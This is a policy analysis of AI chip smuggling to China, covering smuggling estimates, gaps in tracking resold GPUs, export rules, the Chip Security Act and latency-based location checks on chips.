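CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or plausibly the low thousands. Less than two years later, Grunewald and Fist, who also wrote the 2023 paper, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

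| Estimate | Year covered | Chips (90% range) | H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | Hundreds to low thousands | – |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

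The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's comparison. The ChinaTalk row refers to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology.

Much of the increase after 2023 was probably real. Smuggled H100s became much more attractive in October 2023, when Washington banned the A800 and H800 too. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before that month, but that industry sources described large H100 operations by early 2024.

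Estimates also rose because information improved. In 2023 the public evidence was a few reports about tens of chips at a time. By the end of 2024, several newspapers had interviewed brokers who described orders for thousands of chips. Some of that trade may have existed earlier but gone unreported.

Grunewald and Fist considered a second route, in which smugglers run real cloud companies in Southeast Asia and send some of their chips to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They estimated only a 20 percent chance that this happened on a large scale in 2024, alongside the smaller vendors. The two cases that now dominate Epoch AI's list both involve very large buyers, so if the allegations are right, the 2025 paper may have underestimated this route.

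The estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS median for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed the vendor method. They can also change substantially with one case. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

**Chips and H100e.** Comparing a number of chips with a number of H100e can mislead. Between 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's estimate rose by about two-thirds in chips but tripled in H100e, because about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or B300s. Comparing CNAS's 140,000 chips with Epoch AI's 480,000 H100e would suggest that smuggling more than tripled in a year, when the number of chips roughly doubled.

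ChinaTalk made a milder version of this mistake by counting the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100e, assuming nearly all were H100s or H200s. In Epoch AI's reading of the CNAS model, about a third were A100s, which reduces the total to 103,000 H100e.

The unit also understates how useful old chips are for inference, because it ignores memory speed. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e even though its memory is about 60 percent as fast as an H100's. ChinaTalk notes that the H20, which counts as only 0.15 H100e, may be better than an H100 for inference. A stock of used A100s could therefore serve more users than its H100e figure suggests.

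### Can repairs show how many chips there are?

Repair volumes might offer an independent check. Two of the dozen or so repair firms in Shenzhen spoke to Reuters. One handled 500 chips a month and the other at most 200. If all the firms worked at rates within that range, they would repair about 28,800 to 72,000 chips a year.

To turn repairs into a number of chips in use, divide by the share that fails each year. If 100 chips need repair and 10 percent fail annually, there should be about 1,000 in use. The result depends almost entirely on the failure rate:

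| Source of the failure rate | Failures per year | Chips in use, at 28,800 repairs | Chips in use, at 72,000 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A100 specification (CNAS) | 0.92% | 3.1 million | 7.8 million |
| CNAS's assumption for busy data centers | 5% | 576,000 | 1.4 million |
| Meta's H100s during Llama 3 training | 9% | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| Titan, an older supercomputer (CNAS) | 28% | 103,000 | 257,000 |
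| A repair every two years (Reuters' sources) | 50% | 58,000 | 144,000 |

The top row is not believable, and the Titan figure comes from a much older GPU. Even the middle three rows range from about 100,000 to 1.4 million chips, so the check cannot confirm or rule out any of the estimates of smuggling. The calculation also assumes that owners send every broken chip to one of these firms and that no chip comes back twice.

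Many of the repaired chips may not have been smuggled. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before export controls covered them. At Meta's failure rate, those 435,000 chips would need about 39,000 repairs a year, more than the lower estimate for the Shenzhen firms. However, the repairers said they mostly worked on H100s, which are not part of that legal stock. A count of repairs by model would help show how many of the repaired chips could have been bought legally.

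### Chips counted twice and vendors who boast

The vendor method counts sales, and the same chip can be sold more than once. If a Shenzhen trader sells an H100 to a broker, who sells it to a dealer, who sells it to a university, three vendors can each report a sale. Epoch AI doesn't describe a correction for this. If the average chip passed through two vendors, the 150,000 in the example would fall to 75,000.

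Counting chips offered for sale can overstate the total even more easily. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for H100 and H200 products on three Chinese websites, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of about 98,000 GPUs (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). But only some sellers on one of the websites gave stock figures, and several listings could refer to the same stock. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

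Vendors also have reasons to exaggerate. A large stock makes a seller look reliable, and reporters cannot check past sales. The Wall Street Journal had direct contact with 25 of the 70 distributors it identified, and the New York Times spoke to 11 of nearly 100 stores. Even vendors who talk to reporters about selling chips may not have sold any. If 25 vendors are active instead of 75, the example gives 50,000 chips a year.

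Other errors could make the estimate too low. The largest dealers may avoid advertising and reporters, and one dealer the size of Gate of the Era could outsell dozens of small shops.

Adding diversion figures to resale figures can also count the same hardware twice. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes the Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of sales in three months of 2025. At least $510 million worth of the Supermicro-linked servers allegedly went to China in the same period, so up to half of the $1 billion could be those servers. Epoch AI averages its two methods instead of adding such figures together.

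### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has long argued that smuggling is too small to matter. In October 2026, it called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after a security firm detected 32 B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained for years that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On December 1, 2026, he testified to members of the House for almost 12 hours and mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Representative Greg Meeks said afterward that Huang now agreed that some chips had been diverted (Deccan Chronicle, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China,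 Reversing Denials*, 2026). Huang's defense is that Nvidia did not know (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) reports that Huang still denies that Megaspeed, the second-largest case on Epoch AI's list, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia does not appear to have published its own estimate of the total, although it has sales records and inspection results that outside researchers lack.

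The chips in Epoch AI's median estimate represent about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but they would be about a third of China's. "A drop in the bucket" is therefore defensible as a description of Nvidia's worldwide business, but it is a weak reply to the company's critics.

### How many of the smuggled chips were used?

None of these estimates separates new chips from used ones. The closest proxy is the chip model, since an A100 sold in 2024 was more likely to be second-hand than an H100 or B200. The entries Epoch AI labels as A100s total only 466 chips, 400 of them from the Florida prosecution.

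Smuggling models imply many more A100s. Epoch AI's chip mix for 2024 implies that about 17 percent of smuggled chips, or roughly 29,000, were A100s, and the CNAS model implies about 45,000. These numbers depend on assumptions about what vendors sold. Some of the A100s may have been in China since before the export controls, and others may have been unsold new stock.

There is not even a rough figure for H100s, although most of those smuggled in 2024 were probably new. The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates both end before 2026, so they don't cover any increase in used-chip smuggling after A100 prices in China rose.

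## Why is resale the hardest stage of a chip's life to see?

Nobody can count the used A100s and H100s in circulation because nobody keeps a list of who owns them. Nvidia and the server makers usually know a chip's first buyer, but later buyers and sellers deal mainly with each other. If both are in the United States, neither normally has to report the sale to the government.

An ordinary resale therefore leaves fewer records than an ordinary first sale. But smugglers are not necessarily hardest to catch at resale, because a false end user can hide a new server from the day it is delivered, as allegedly happened in the largest known cases.

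### One H100 from factory to third user

In a hypothetical example, Nvidia ships an H100 module from Taiwan to a server builder in California in 2023. The builder installs it in an eight-GPU server, which a distributor sells to a cloud company in Texas. In 2027 a broker arranges the server's sale to a neocloud in Oregon. Two years later the neocloud sells it to an export dealer, who ships it to a company in Germany.

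Nobody in this chain breaks the law, and the table assumes ordinary record-keeping.

| Handover | Who knows the serial number | Who knows the new owner | Who knows the location | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server builder | Both companies | Both companies | Both companies | The importer declares the shipment to US customs |
| Server builder to distributor | Both companies | Both companies | Both companies | Nobody |
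| Distributor to Texas cloud company | Server builder, distributor and cloud company | The same three, and Nvidia if the order is large | Cloud company, and whoever services the server | Nobody |
| Texas cloud company to Oregon neocloud, through a broker | Buyer and seller, if the invoice lists it | Buyer, seller and broker | Buyer, seller and freight company | Nobody |
| Oregon neocloud to export dealer | Buyer and seller, if the invoice lists it | Buyer and seller | Dealer and freight company | Nobody |
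| Export dealer to German company | Buyer and seller, if the invoice lists it | Buyer, seller and the US government | Buyer, seller and freight company; the government knows the declared destination | The exporter or its freight forwarder |

According to Grunewald and Fist, Nvidia often helps negotiate large orders even when a server builder makes the sale. Nvidia would probably know the Texas company's name if that company bought hundreds of servers, but might not if it bought one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, that supply many more small resellers around the world. Nvidia can therefore lose track of a chip even before its first user receives it.

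The US government could learn about this H100 when it enters the country and again when it leaves six years later, but neither the import record nor the export record would normally list its serial number.

### Where the records stop

The biggest gap is in sales between American companies. The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security applies its license requirements to exports, reexports and transfers inside a foreign country, so they don't cover a sale from Texas to Oregon. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers, but its summary does not mention dealers who sell only within the United States. It is illegal for these dealers to knowingly supply an illegal exporter, but they don't have to report their sales to anyone.

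Most proposals for closer tracking would cover only chips that are abroad or being sent there. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) called for a registry of the current owners of controlled chips outside the United States. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would cover chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Neither would cover our H100 during its first six years.

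The general record-keeping rules for exporters also do not require inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald. An exception is certain data centers with advance approval to receive chips, which must keep such logs and report twice a year. An inspector who visits any other site may find 900 H100s and have no list showing whether there should be 1,000.

The exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see these export filings, but the public cannot. The filings record what a foreign company has received, not what it still has. If a German company imports 1,000 H100s and sells 400 of them, the filings will still show 1,000.

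If those 400 chips are sold to a buyer in Poland, there will be no new US filing, because the chips are not leaving the United States. American export law still applies to them, but nobody has to report a sale to the US government if it needs no license.

The November rule narrows this gap in the five countries where a local resale now requires a license or a report. Honest sellers in Malaysia therefore create a government record, unlike those in Germany or Texas.

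**Warranties and contracts.** An owner who makes a warranty claim normally has to give the manufacturer a serial number and an address for the replacement. This is one of the few times after the first sale when a manufacturer might notice that a chip has moved. A typical three-year warranty on our H100 would run out in 2026, a year before the Texas company sells it. The Oregon neocloud would then probably use an independent repair firm, which has no reason to tell Nvidia.

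Contracts have a similar weakness. Some chip companies forbid their customers to resell, according to an industry association's list of anti-smuggling measures that Grunewald and Fist cite. But such contracts normally bind only the customers who signed them, not anyone who buys the chips from them.

Large sales are less likely than small ones to appear in public. Grunewald and Fist expect big buyers in China to negotiate directly with suppliers, because this probably gets them lower prices and more reliable delivery. The same is likely true in the United States, where the eBay listing of 9,600 A100s was unusual.

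A broker knows more about a resale than the public does, but often less than an investigator would need. He may know both companies' names and the price without ever seeing a serial number. If two brokers share a deal, each may know only the buyer or only the seller. A surprise inspection of a broker's office would find no chips, because the servers go straight from seller to buyer.

GPUs are harder to trace when a server is sold for parts. An eight-GPU server has a serial number on its case and another on each GPU module, but an invoice for an H100 server may list only the case number. If a refurbisher later sells the modules to eight buyers, an investigator can't use that invoice to trace any of the modules.

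There is some evidence that smugglers have moved parts this way. Grunewald and Fist found Chinese retailers advertising servers made by Chinese companies, including Inspur, with restricted Nvidia chips inside. They infer that modules or cards were entering China separately and someone was assembling the servers there. That is plausible for H100s, but any servers with A100s could have been built before the controls.

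Repairs can confuse the record further. The serial number Nvidia's software displays belongs to the board, not the processor on it. If a repairer in Shenzhen moves a working processor to a board from a dead module, the software will probably display the dead module's number from then on.

### Why investigators struggle to fill the gaps

Export controls depend on someone checking the end user after the sale and noticing when chips pass through a third country. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

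According to Grunewald and Fist, existing law gives chip companies little reason to collect the information that officials need. To act on a suspected case, officials must know which company exported the chips, who was involved and the chips' serial numbers. Chip companies are best placed to collect this, but an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation. The government can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to. A company therefore takes little legal risk by asking only the required questions, and may lose sales if it asks more.

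According to Avellar and Grunewald, the law requires exporters to investigate warning signs they see and forbids them from deliberately avoiding information. But Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew that the reseller planned to divert them. Each further sale makes them less likely to know.

Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but it is hard to prove what they did because the invoices are in their own offices. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to follow a chip through foreign companies without formal agreements between governments. They suggest limiting document checks to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, which would leave out most of the trade in used chips.

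The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to do this work. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau's enforcement budget was about $55 million in 2024. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly restrict its investigations inside China.

Independent researchers have similar trouble. They learned a lot about chip smuggling to Russia by taking apart Russian military equipment that Ukrainian soldiers had collected, but nobody can do the same with a Chinese data center.

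### Is resale really the least visible stage?

The best argument that resale is the hardest stage to see is the number of owners a resold chip has had. Suppose an investigator finds our H100 in Shenzhen and reads its serial number. Nvidia can identify the server builder, the builder can identify the distributor, and so on, until a company has lost its records or won't share them. If each handover has an 80 percent chance of being traceable, the investigator has a 51 percent chance of tracing the chip through the three handovers to the first user (0.8³), but only a 26 percent chance of tracing it through all six (0.8⁶). The 80 percent figure is invented, but any figure below 100 makes a longer chain harder to trace.

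Gigabyte tried to trace the Blackwell rack in Shanghai, but the public trail ends with the first customer in Malaysia, as we would expect from this argument.

New checks may widen the gap in visibility between a chip's first user and later ones. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That requirement doesn't cover universities or dealers, and the software can't monitor a chip that is switched off on a dealer's shelf. Avellar and Grunewald note that remote location checks reveal little about chips in transit or storage, which is where a chip is likely to be while it changes hands.

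Grunewald and Fist also expect most smuggling to happen after distributors have sold the chips. This includes smuggling of new servers that pass through several small resellers before anyone uses them, so their prediction doesn't show that used chips are a large part of the problem.

The main objection is that a new server can be hidden just as well. Grunewald and Fist cite a case from The Information in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped set up a local company to place the order and rented data-center space to hold the GPUs in case Nvidia came to inspect them. The GPUs went to China some weeks later. The scheme concealed them even though they had only one declared buyer.

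In the Supermicro-linked case, the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on the fake servers they showed to inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during a visit. A false record can be worse than a missing one, because inspectors who rely on it go to the wrong building and leave reassured.

False records can help prosecutors, because a signed false statement about the end user can become evidence of a crime. When a dealer sells eight used A100s for cash and keeps no serial numbers, there may be no record to disprove.

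Resale is also more public than it seems. Anyone could have found the Chinese listings that Grunewald and Fist counted, whereas a company that diverts new servers doesn't need to advertise. But the listings are little help in tracing a particular chip, since few sellers would publish a serial number.

Rented computing power raises a different problem, which is that the user is hidden. The chip stays in one building and has one owner, so there is no shipment to inspect. The government ruled in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So data centers had little reason to collect the information officials now want. Morrison Foerster adds that the November rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were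 legal.

The new license requirement applies when a data center provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800) or 2,400 A100s. Below that level, a foreign data center can serve Chinese customers without a license, and outsiders may never learn about it.

Even so, remote access has attracted plenty of official attention. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He did not mention used chips in his opening statement, perhaps because they have escaped notice or do not yet matter much.

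A lawful resale inside the United States is harder for outsiders to see than a lawful first sale, because fewer companies know about it and no export filing exists. The comparison is much less clear for smuggling, because the largest known schemes allegedly deceived the manufacturer at the first sale. Nobody has found used-chip smuggling on anything like that scale, although the missing records would make it hard to find.

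### What happens when companies replace their H100s?

The used market is still small, partly because most H100s remain with their first owners. H100s from 2023 and 2024 will reach replacement age between 2027 and 2030, based on the lifespans that neoclouds assume in their accounts. Microsoft would keep its H100s until about 2030 if it retired them at the same age as its V100s.

Suppose owners retire one million H100s in a year and resell half of them. If 1% of the resold chips end up in China illegally, that is 5,000 chips, and if 10% do, it is 50,000, with about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. That would be a modest addition, but it could fill three clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.

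For this to happen, owners would have to sell their H100s. In early 2026, many were still renting them out instead. A long shortage would keep many of these chips with their current owners, while a sudden surplus of newer chips could lead those owners to sell all at once.

Prices in China would also have to be high enough to cover the cost of smuggling. A used eight-GPU H100 server costs up to about $180,000 in the United States. If smuggling it costs $100,000, as in the earlier example, a dealer must sell it in China for $280,000 to break even, or 1.6 times the American price. If the American price falls to $80,000 by 2029, the dealer must sell it for $180,000, or 2.3 times the American price. Whole servers therefore become less attractive to smuggle as they get cheaper, unless the cost of moving them falls too. Smugglers might then prefer to take old servers apart and move only the modules.

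Chinese buyers would also need a reason to want a chip that is six or seven years old. They might want one if newer Nvidia chips remain scarce in China and Chinese alternatives remain worse.

Finally, the effect on visibility depends on how many chips the owners sell at a time. Selling 500,000 H100s in lots of 1,024 would take about 490 sales, mostly between companies large enough to have compliance staff. Selling them in lots of eight would take 62,500. Grunewald and Fist warn that buyers in China can combine small orders into much larger clusters. But the reporting rule they proposed in 2025 would cover only transfers of more than 100 chips that involve a foreign place or company, so it would miss all the eight-chip sales.

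## What could be checked when a used chip changes hands?

Sellers, marketplaces and governments could all check more than they do now when a used GPU changes owner. Asking questions about the buyer takes little effort and would stop careless smugglers, but a well-prepared front company could answer most of them. A test of the chip's location would be harder to fool, but it exists only as a rough prototype for the H100 and apparently not at all for the A100. No check helps much when the buyer and seller both want to hide the sale.

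### What a seller can ask

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its most specific advice to sellers, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The guidance lists eleven warning signs and seven steps for checking new customers. It doesn't distinguish between new and used chips, and several of the signs apply to American as well as foreign customers. It creates no new rule, but a seller who ignores an obvious warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

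Suppose a Texas dealer receives an order for 64 used H100s, in eight servers, for about $1.4 million. The buyer is a cloud company in Manila that registered six months ago. It has a one-page website and a shared office, and it wants the servers sent to a freight company. The Philippines is not one of the five countries where the November rule added a license requirement, so the dealer's questions may be the last serious check before the servers leave.

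| Warning sign in the guidance | Does this order show it? | What the dealer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Yes, because it did not exist | Names and business history of the owners |
| Little or no online presence | Yes | Business license and references |
| Address is a virtual office or similar | Yes | Address where the staff work |
| Goods go to a company with no use for them | Yes | Delivery straight to the data center |
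| Installation address unknown | Yes | Contract with the data center |
| Location of the parent company unknown | Not yet clear | Ownership records |
| Data center cannot confirm enough power, cooling and space | Not yet clear | Written confirmation from the data center |
| Cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese-headquartered | Not yet clear | Signed statement |

The first sign is weak evidence because every company founded after October 2022 shows it. The question about power is more useful. Eight H100 servers draw up to 80 kilowatts, so the dealer can call the data center and ask whether it has reserved that much for this customer. BIS also recommends a visit or an independent auditor, which would be affordable on a $1.4 million order.

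BIS guidance suggests asking whether the customer will use the chips, keep them in stock or resell them, and if they are for resale, who the next buyer is. The customer should also promise to pass the US requirements on to its own buyers. If every seller did this, a chip would be checked at each resale, but one careless dealer is enough to interrupt the checks.

The Tampa company in the Florida case, which called itself a real-estate business while buying AI chips, would have had trouble answering these questions. They would have worked less well against the Malaysian broker who rented data-center space to show inspectors, and they would not work at all if the dealer were part of the scheme.

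The dealer pays for the checks. If they take an employee one day and cost $800, that is 0.06 percent of the value of the Manila order, but 10 percent of the price of a single $8,000 A100.

### What a marketplace can check

A marketplace handles many sales, so its operator can notice patterns that a single dealer would miss. Nodestream and Stoa already screen their users, but neither they nor Compute Exchange appear to publish a rule that every listing must include serial numbers.

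A marketplace could require sellers to upload the serial number of each GPU, then hide the numbers from the public but compare them with earlier listings. If two sellers offered the same 64 H100s, at least one of them would probably not have the chips. If marketplaces also shared their records, they might notice that an H100 sold to a company in Ohio in March was for sale in Hong Kong in June.

Checking serial numbers at participating marketplaces would catch fake listings, some stolen chips and some careless smuggling. It would miss a chip that goes to China after one private sale and never returns to one of those marketplaces. A smuggler can also copy a serial-number sticker. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming them with a cryptographic test of the running chip. The chip signs a random message with a secret key stored inside it, so a copied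 sticker is not enough to pass.

The marketplace would pay to run the system and would probably recover the money through fees. It might run the system even if no law required it, because the same records would protect its customers from fraud.

### Monitoring listings and prices

Researchers could learn more from the public part of the market by saving every A100 and H100 listing on the main American and Chinese sites each week, removing duplicates, and recording the price, quantity, condition and seller. This would mostly take staff time, and the companies that sell price indexes already do some of it.

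The most useful result might be a monthly price series for used H100s in China, which nobody seems to publish. It would show whether prices were approaching the level at which smuggling used servers becomes profitable, about 1.6 times the American price under the earlier assumptions. It would not show how many chips were being smuggled.

Test purchases could help show where used chips came from. An investigator would buy an H100 in Shenzhen, read its serial number and ask Nvidia who first bought it. If one smuggling route supplied 20 percent of the H100s on sale, ten random purchases would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of its chips (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The ten chips would cost $250,000 at $25,000 each, or less than half a percent of BIS's 2024 enforcement budget. But sellers who deal with strangers may not be typical, and Nvidia's records might identify only the first owner.

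According to BIS guidance, US rules forbid people to proceed with a transaction when they know that an export violation has occurred. American researchers who knowingly bought a smuggled chip could therefore break the law, so BIS would have to make or authorize the purchases.

Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, suggest much broader monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments checking compliance with an AI treaty should track chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because developers can spread a large training run across many smaller sites.

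*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate the AI chips already in circulation. Intelligence and police agencies would combine supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, public information, electricity data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Listings of used chips would be an obvious source of public information.

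The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That is two H100 servers or 50 A100s, so three purchases of eight H100s would exceed the limit. Small resales, which most current proposals ignore, would therefore matter a great deal. Governments would bear most of the cost. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

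### How a chip's reply time limits where it can be

A location check starts with a trusted server at a known address. The server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time taken limits how far away it can be. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

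maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If one of the 64 H100s replies to a server in Manila within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is more than 1,100 kilometers from Manila, because a reply from there would take at least 11 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since the chip could be in Manila behind a busy network.

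Smugglers could also exploit the extra time a server allows for busy networks. Suppose chips that really are in Manila reply in 3 to 15 milliseconds, so the server accepts any reply within 15. A smuggler could leave a computer in Manila that forwards each message to the chip in Shenzhen over a fast private line. The detour adds about 11 or 12 milliseconds to the 3-millisecond minimum, so the chip could narrowly pass.

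According to Rajaraman and colleagues, each millisecond of tolerance in reply time generally lets a detour of about 100 kilometers go undetected. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package to make reply times more consistent. In their simulations, this cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the server rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometers away. However, nobody can add such a radio to an H100 that Nvidia has already sold.

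Even without an attack, the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Manila from Shenzhen, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait.

**Older chips.** Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. Nvidia's own version will reportedly start with the newer Blackwell chips. H100s already in use would probably need a software or firmware update, which a dealer could install during testing. There seems to be no published prototype for the A100, which predates Nvidia's standard system for proving a GPU's identity remotely. Nvidia introduced that system with the H100's generation.

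The location check would be most useful just after delivery. An escrow agent could hold back 10 percent of the payment until all 64 H100s had responded from the declared data center in Manila. A smuggler would then have to install them there first or set up a relay that made them appear to be there. The buyer could still move the chips a month later, so the server would need to repeat the check at random times. A chip that is switched off cannot respond, so a missing response may mean that the chip is in China or that it is broken.

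Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They expect chip makers to set up both. If owners resold 500,000 H100s a year, as in the earlier example, the servers would cost at most $25 per resold chip.

A physical check may be more realistic for A100s. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would work on any model, but BIS would need a registry of owners that is updated after every resale.

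Suppose a company has secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 registered A100s. A request for 20 chosen at random would have about an 88 percent chance of including a missing one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little work because data centers already replace faulty GPUs. But the replacement rate they cite is 0.45 percent a year, or four or five chips in 1,000, so a request for 20 would be more than four times the number normally replaced in a year. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacements, as they suggest, though that would shift more of the cost to the government.

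### Would the Chip Security Act or Nvidia's software reach second owners?

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check or inventory for advanced chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, several sources expected it to become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks' office.

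Senator Tim Scott, whose committee handles export controls, backed the plan on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported a day later that Scott's approval was the last needed but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. It could still be dropped from the defense bill, as a different chip bill was in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it.

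The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". According to the text that Rehman quotes, this could be a periodic audit or inventory instead of a feature of the chip, and the department would choose among the options. It could therefore accept audits for A100s that lack location verification. Rehman objects that the bill does not require surprise inspections, so an owner could hide the evidence before the auditors arrive.

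The bill covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so it seems to apply to a used H100 that one German company sells to another, even if the chip left the United States years earlier. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August was clearer about the timing, requiring the chip to have a security mechanism before it changed hands abroad.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already help locate chips using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Using it has been voluntary, and Nvidia has not said when its new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States will start, according to Voltgrid News. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records will support BIS audits.

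| Second owner of an H100 | Nvidia's new requirement | Chip Security Act, March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| University in Texas | No | No |
| Neocloud in Oregon | No | No |
| University in Germany | No | Probably, if it buys the chip after the rule starts |
| Neocloud in Malaysia | Unclear for chips bought used | Probably, if it buys the chip after the rule starts |
| Unlicensed buyer in Shenzhen | No | In theory, but the buyer would probably ignore it |

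Nvidia's main leverage over a neocloud is the threat to withhold new chips, which matters little to a company that buys only used ones. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a server's owner can also disable or remove this kind of monitoring software. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, about 1 percent of the eight million that large cloud companies buy each year, based on Philpot's spending estimates.

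The software could still help indirectly. If an owner removed it before a sale, Nvidia would have a record of when the chip stopped reporting and roughly where it was. A marketplace that could check a serial number against those records would know which earlier owner to ask about.

### Who would bear the burden?

Stricter checks would be hardest on small, lawful buyers. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that under the November export rule, honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". A university buying one used card would have less money and staff for paperwork than his customers do.

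Lighter checks for small orders would help. BIS already treats a home address as a warning sign only if the order is too large for personal use. But a smuggler can split a large order into small ones. A marketplace could add up each customer's purchases over a year and ask more questions after the sixteenth GPU, for example, but it would not see what the customer bought elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that checks may push sales into private channels. A dealer who wants to avoid questions can leave Nodestream and call a broker, and investigators then can't see the listing or the price. Honest owners have some incentive to stay because a documented history should make a chip easier to sell. Lenders could add to that incentive by accepting only GPUs with recorded serial numbers as collateral, but these incentives would not deter a dealer whose customer in Shenzhen pays twice the American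 price.

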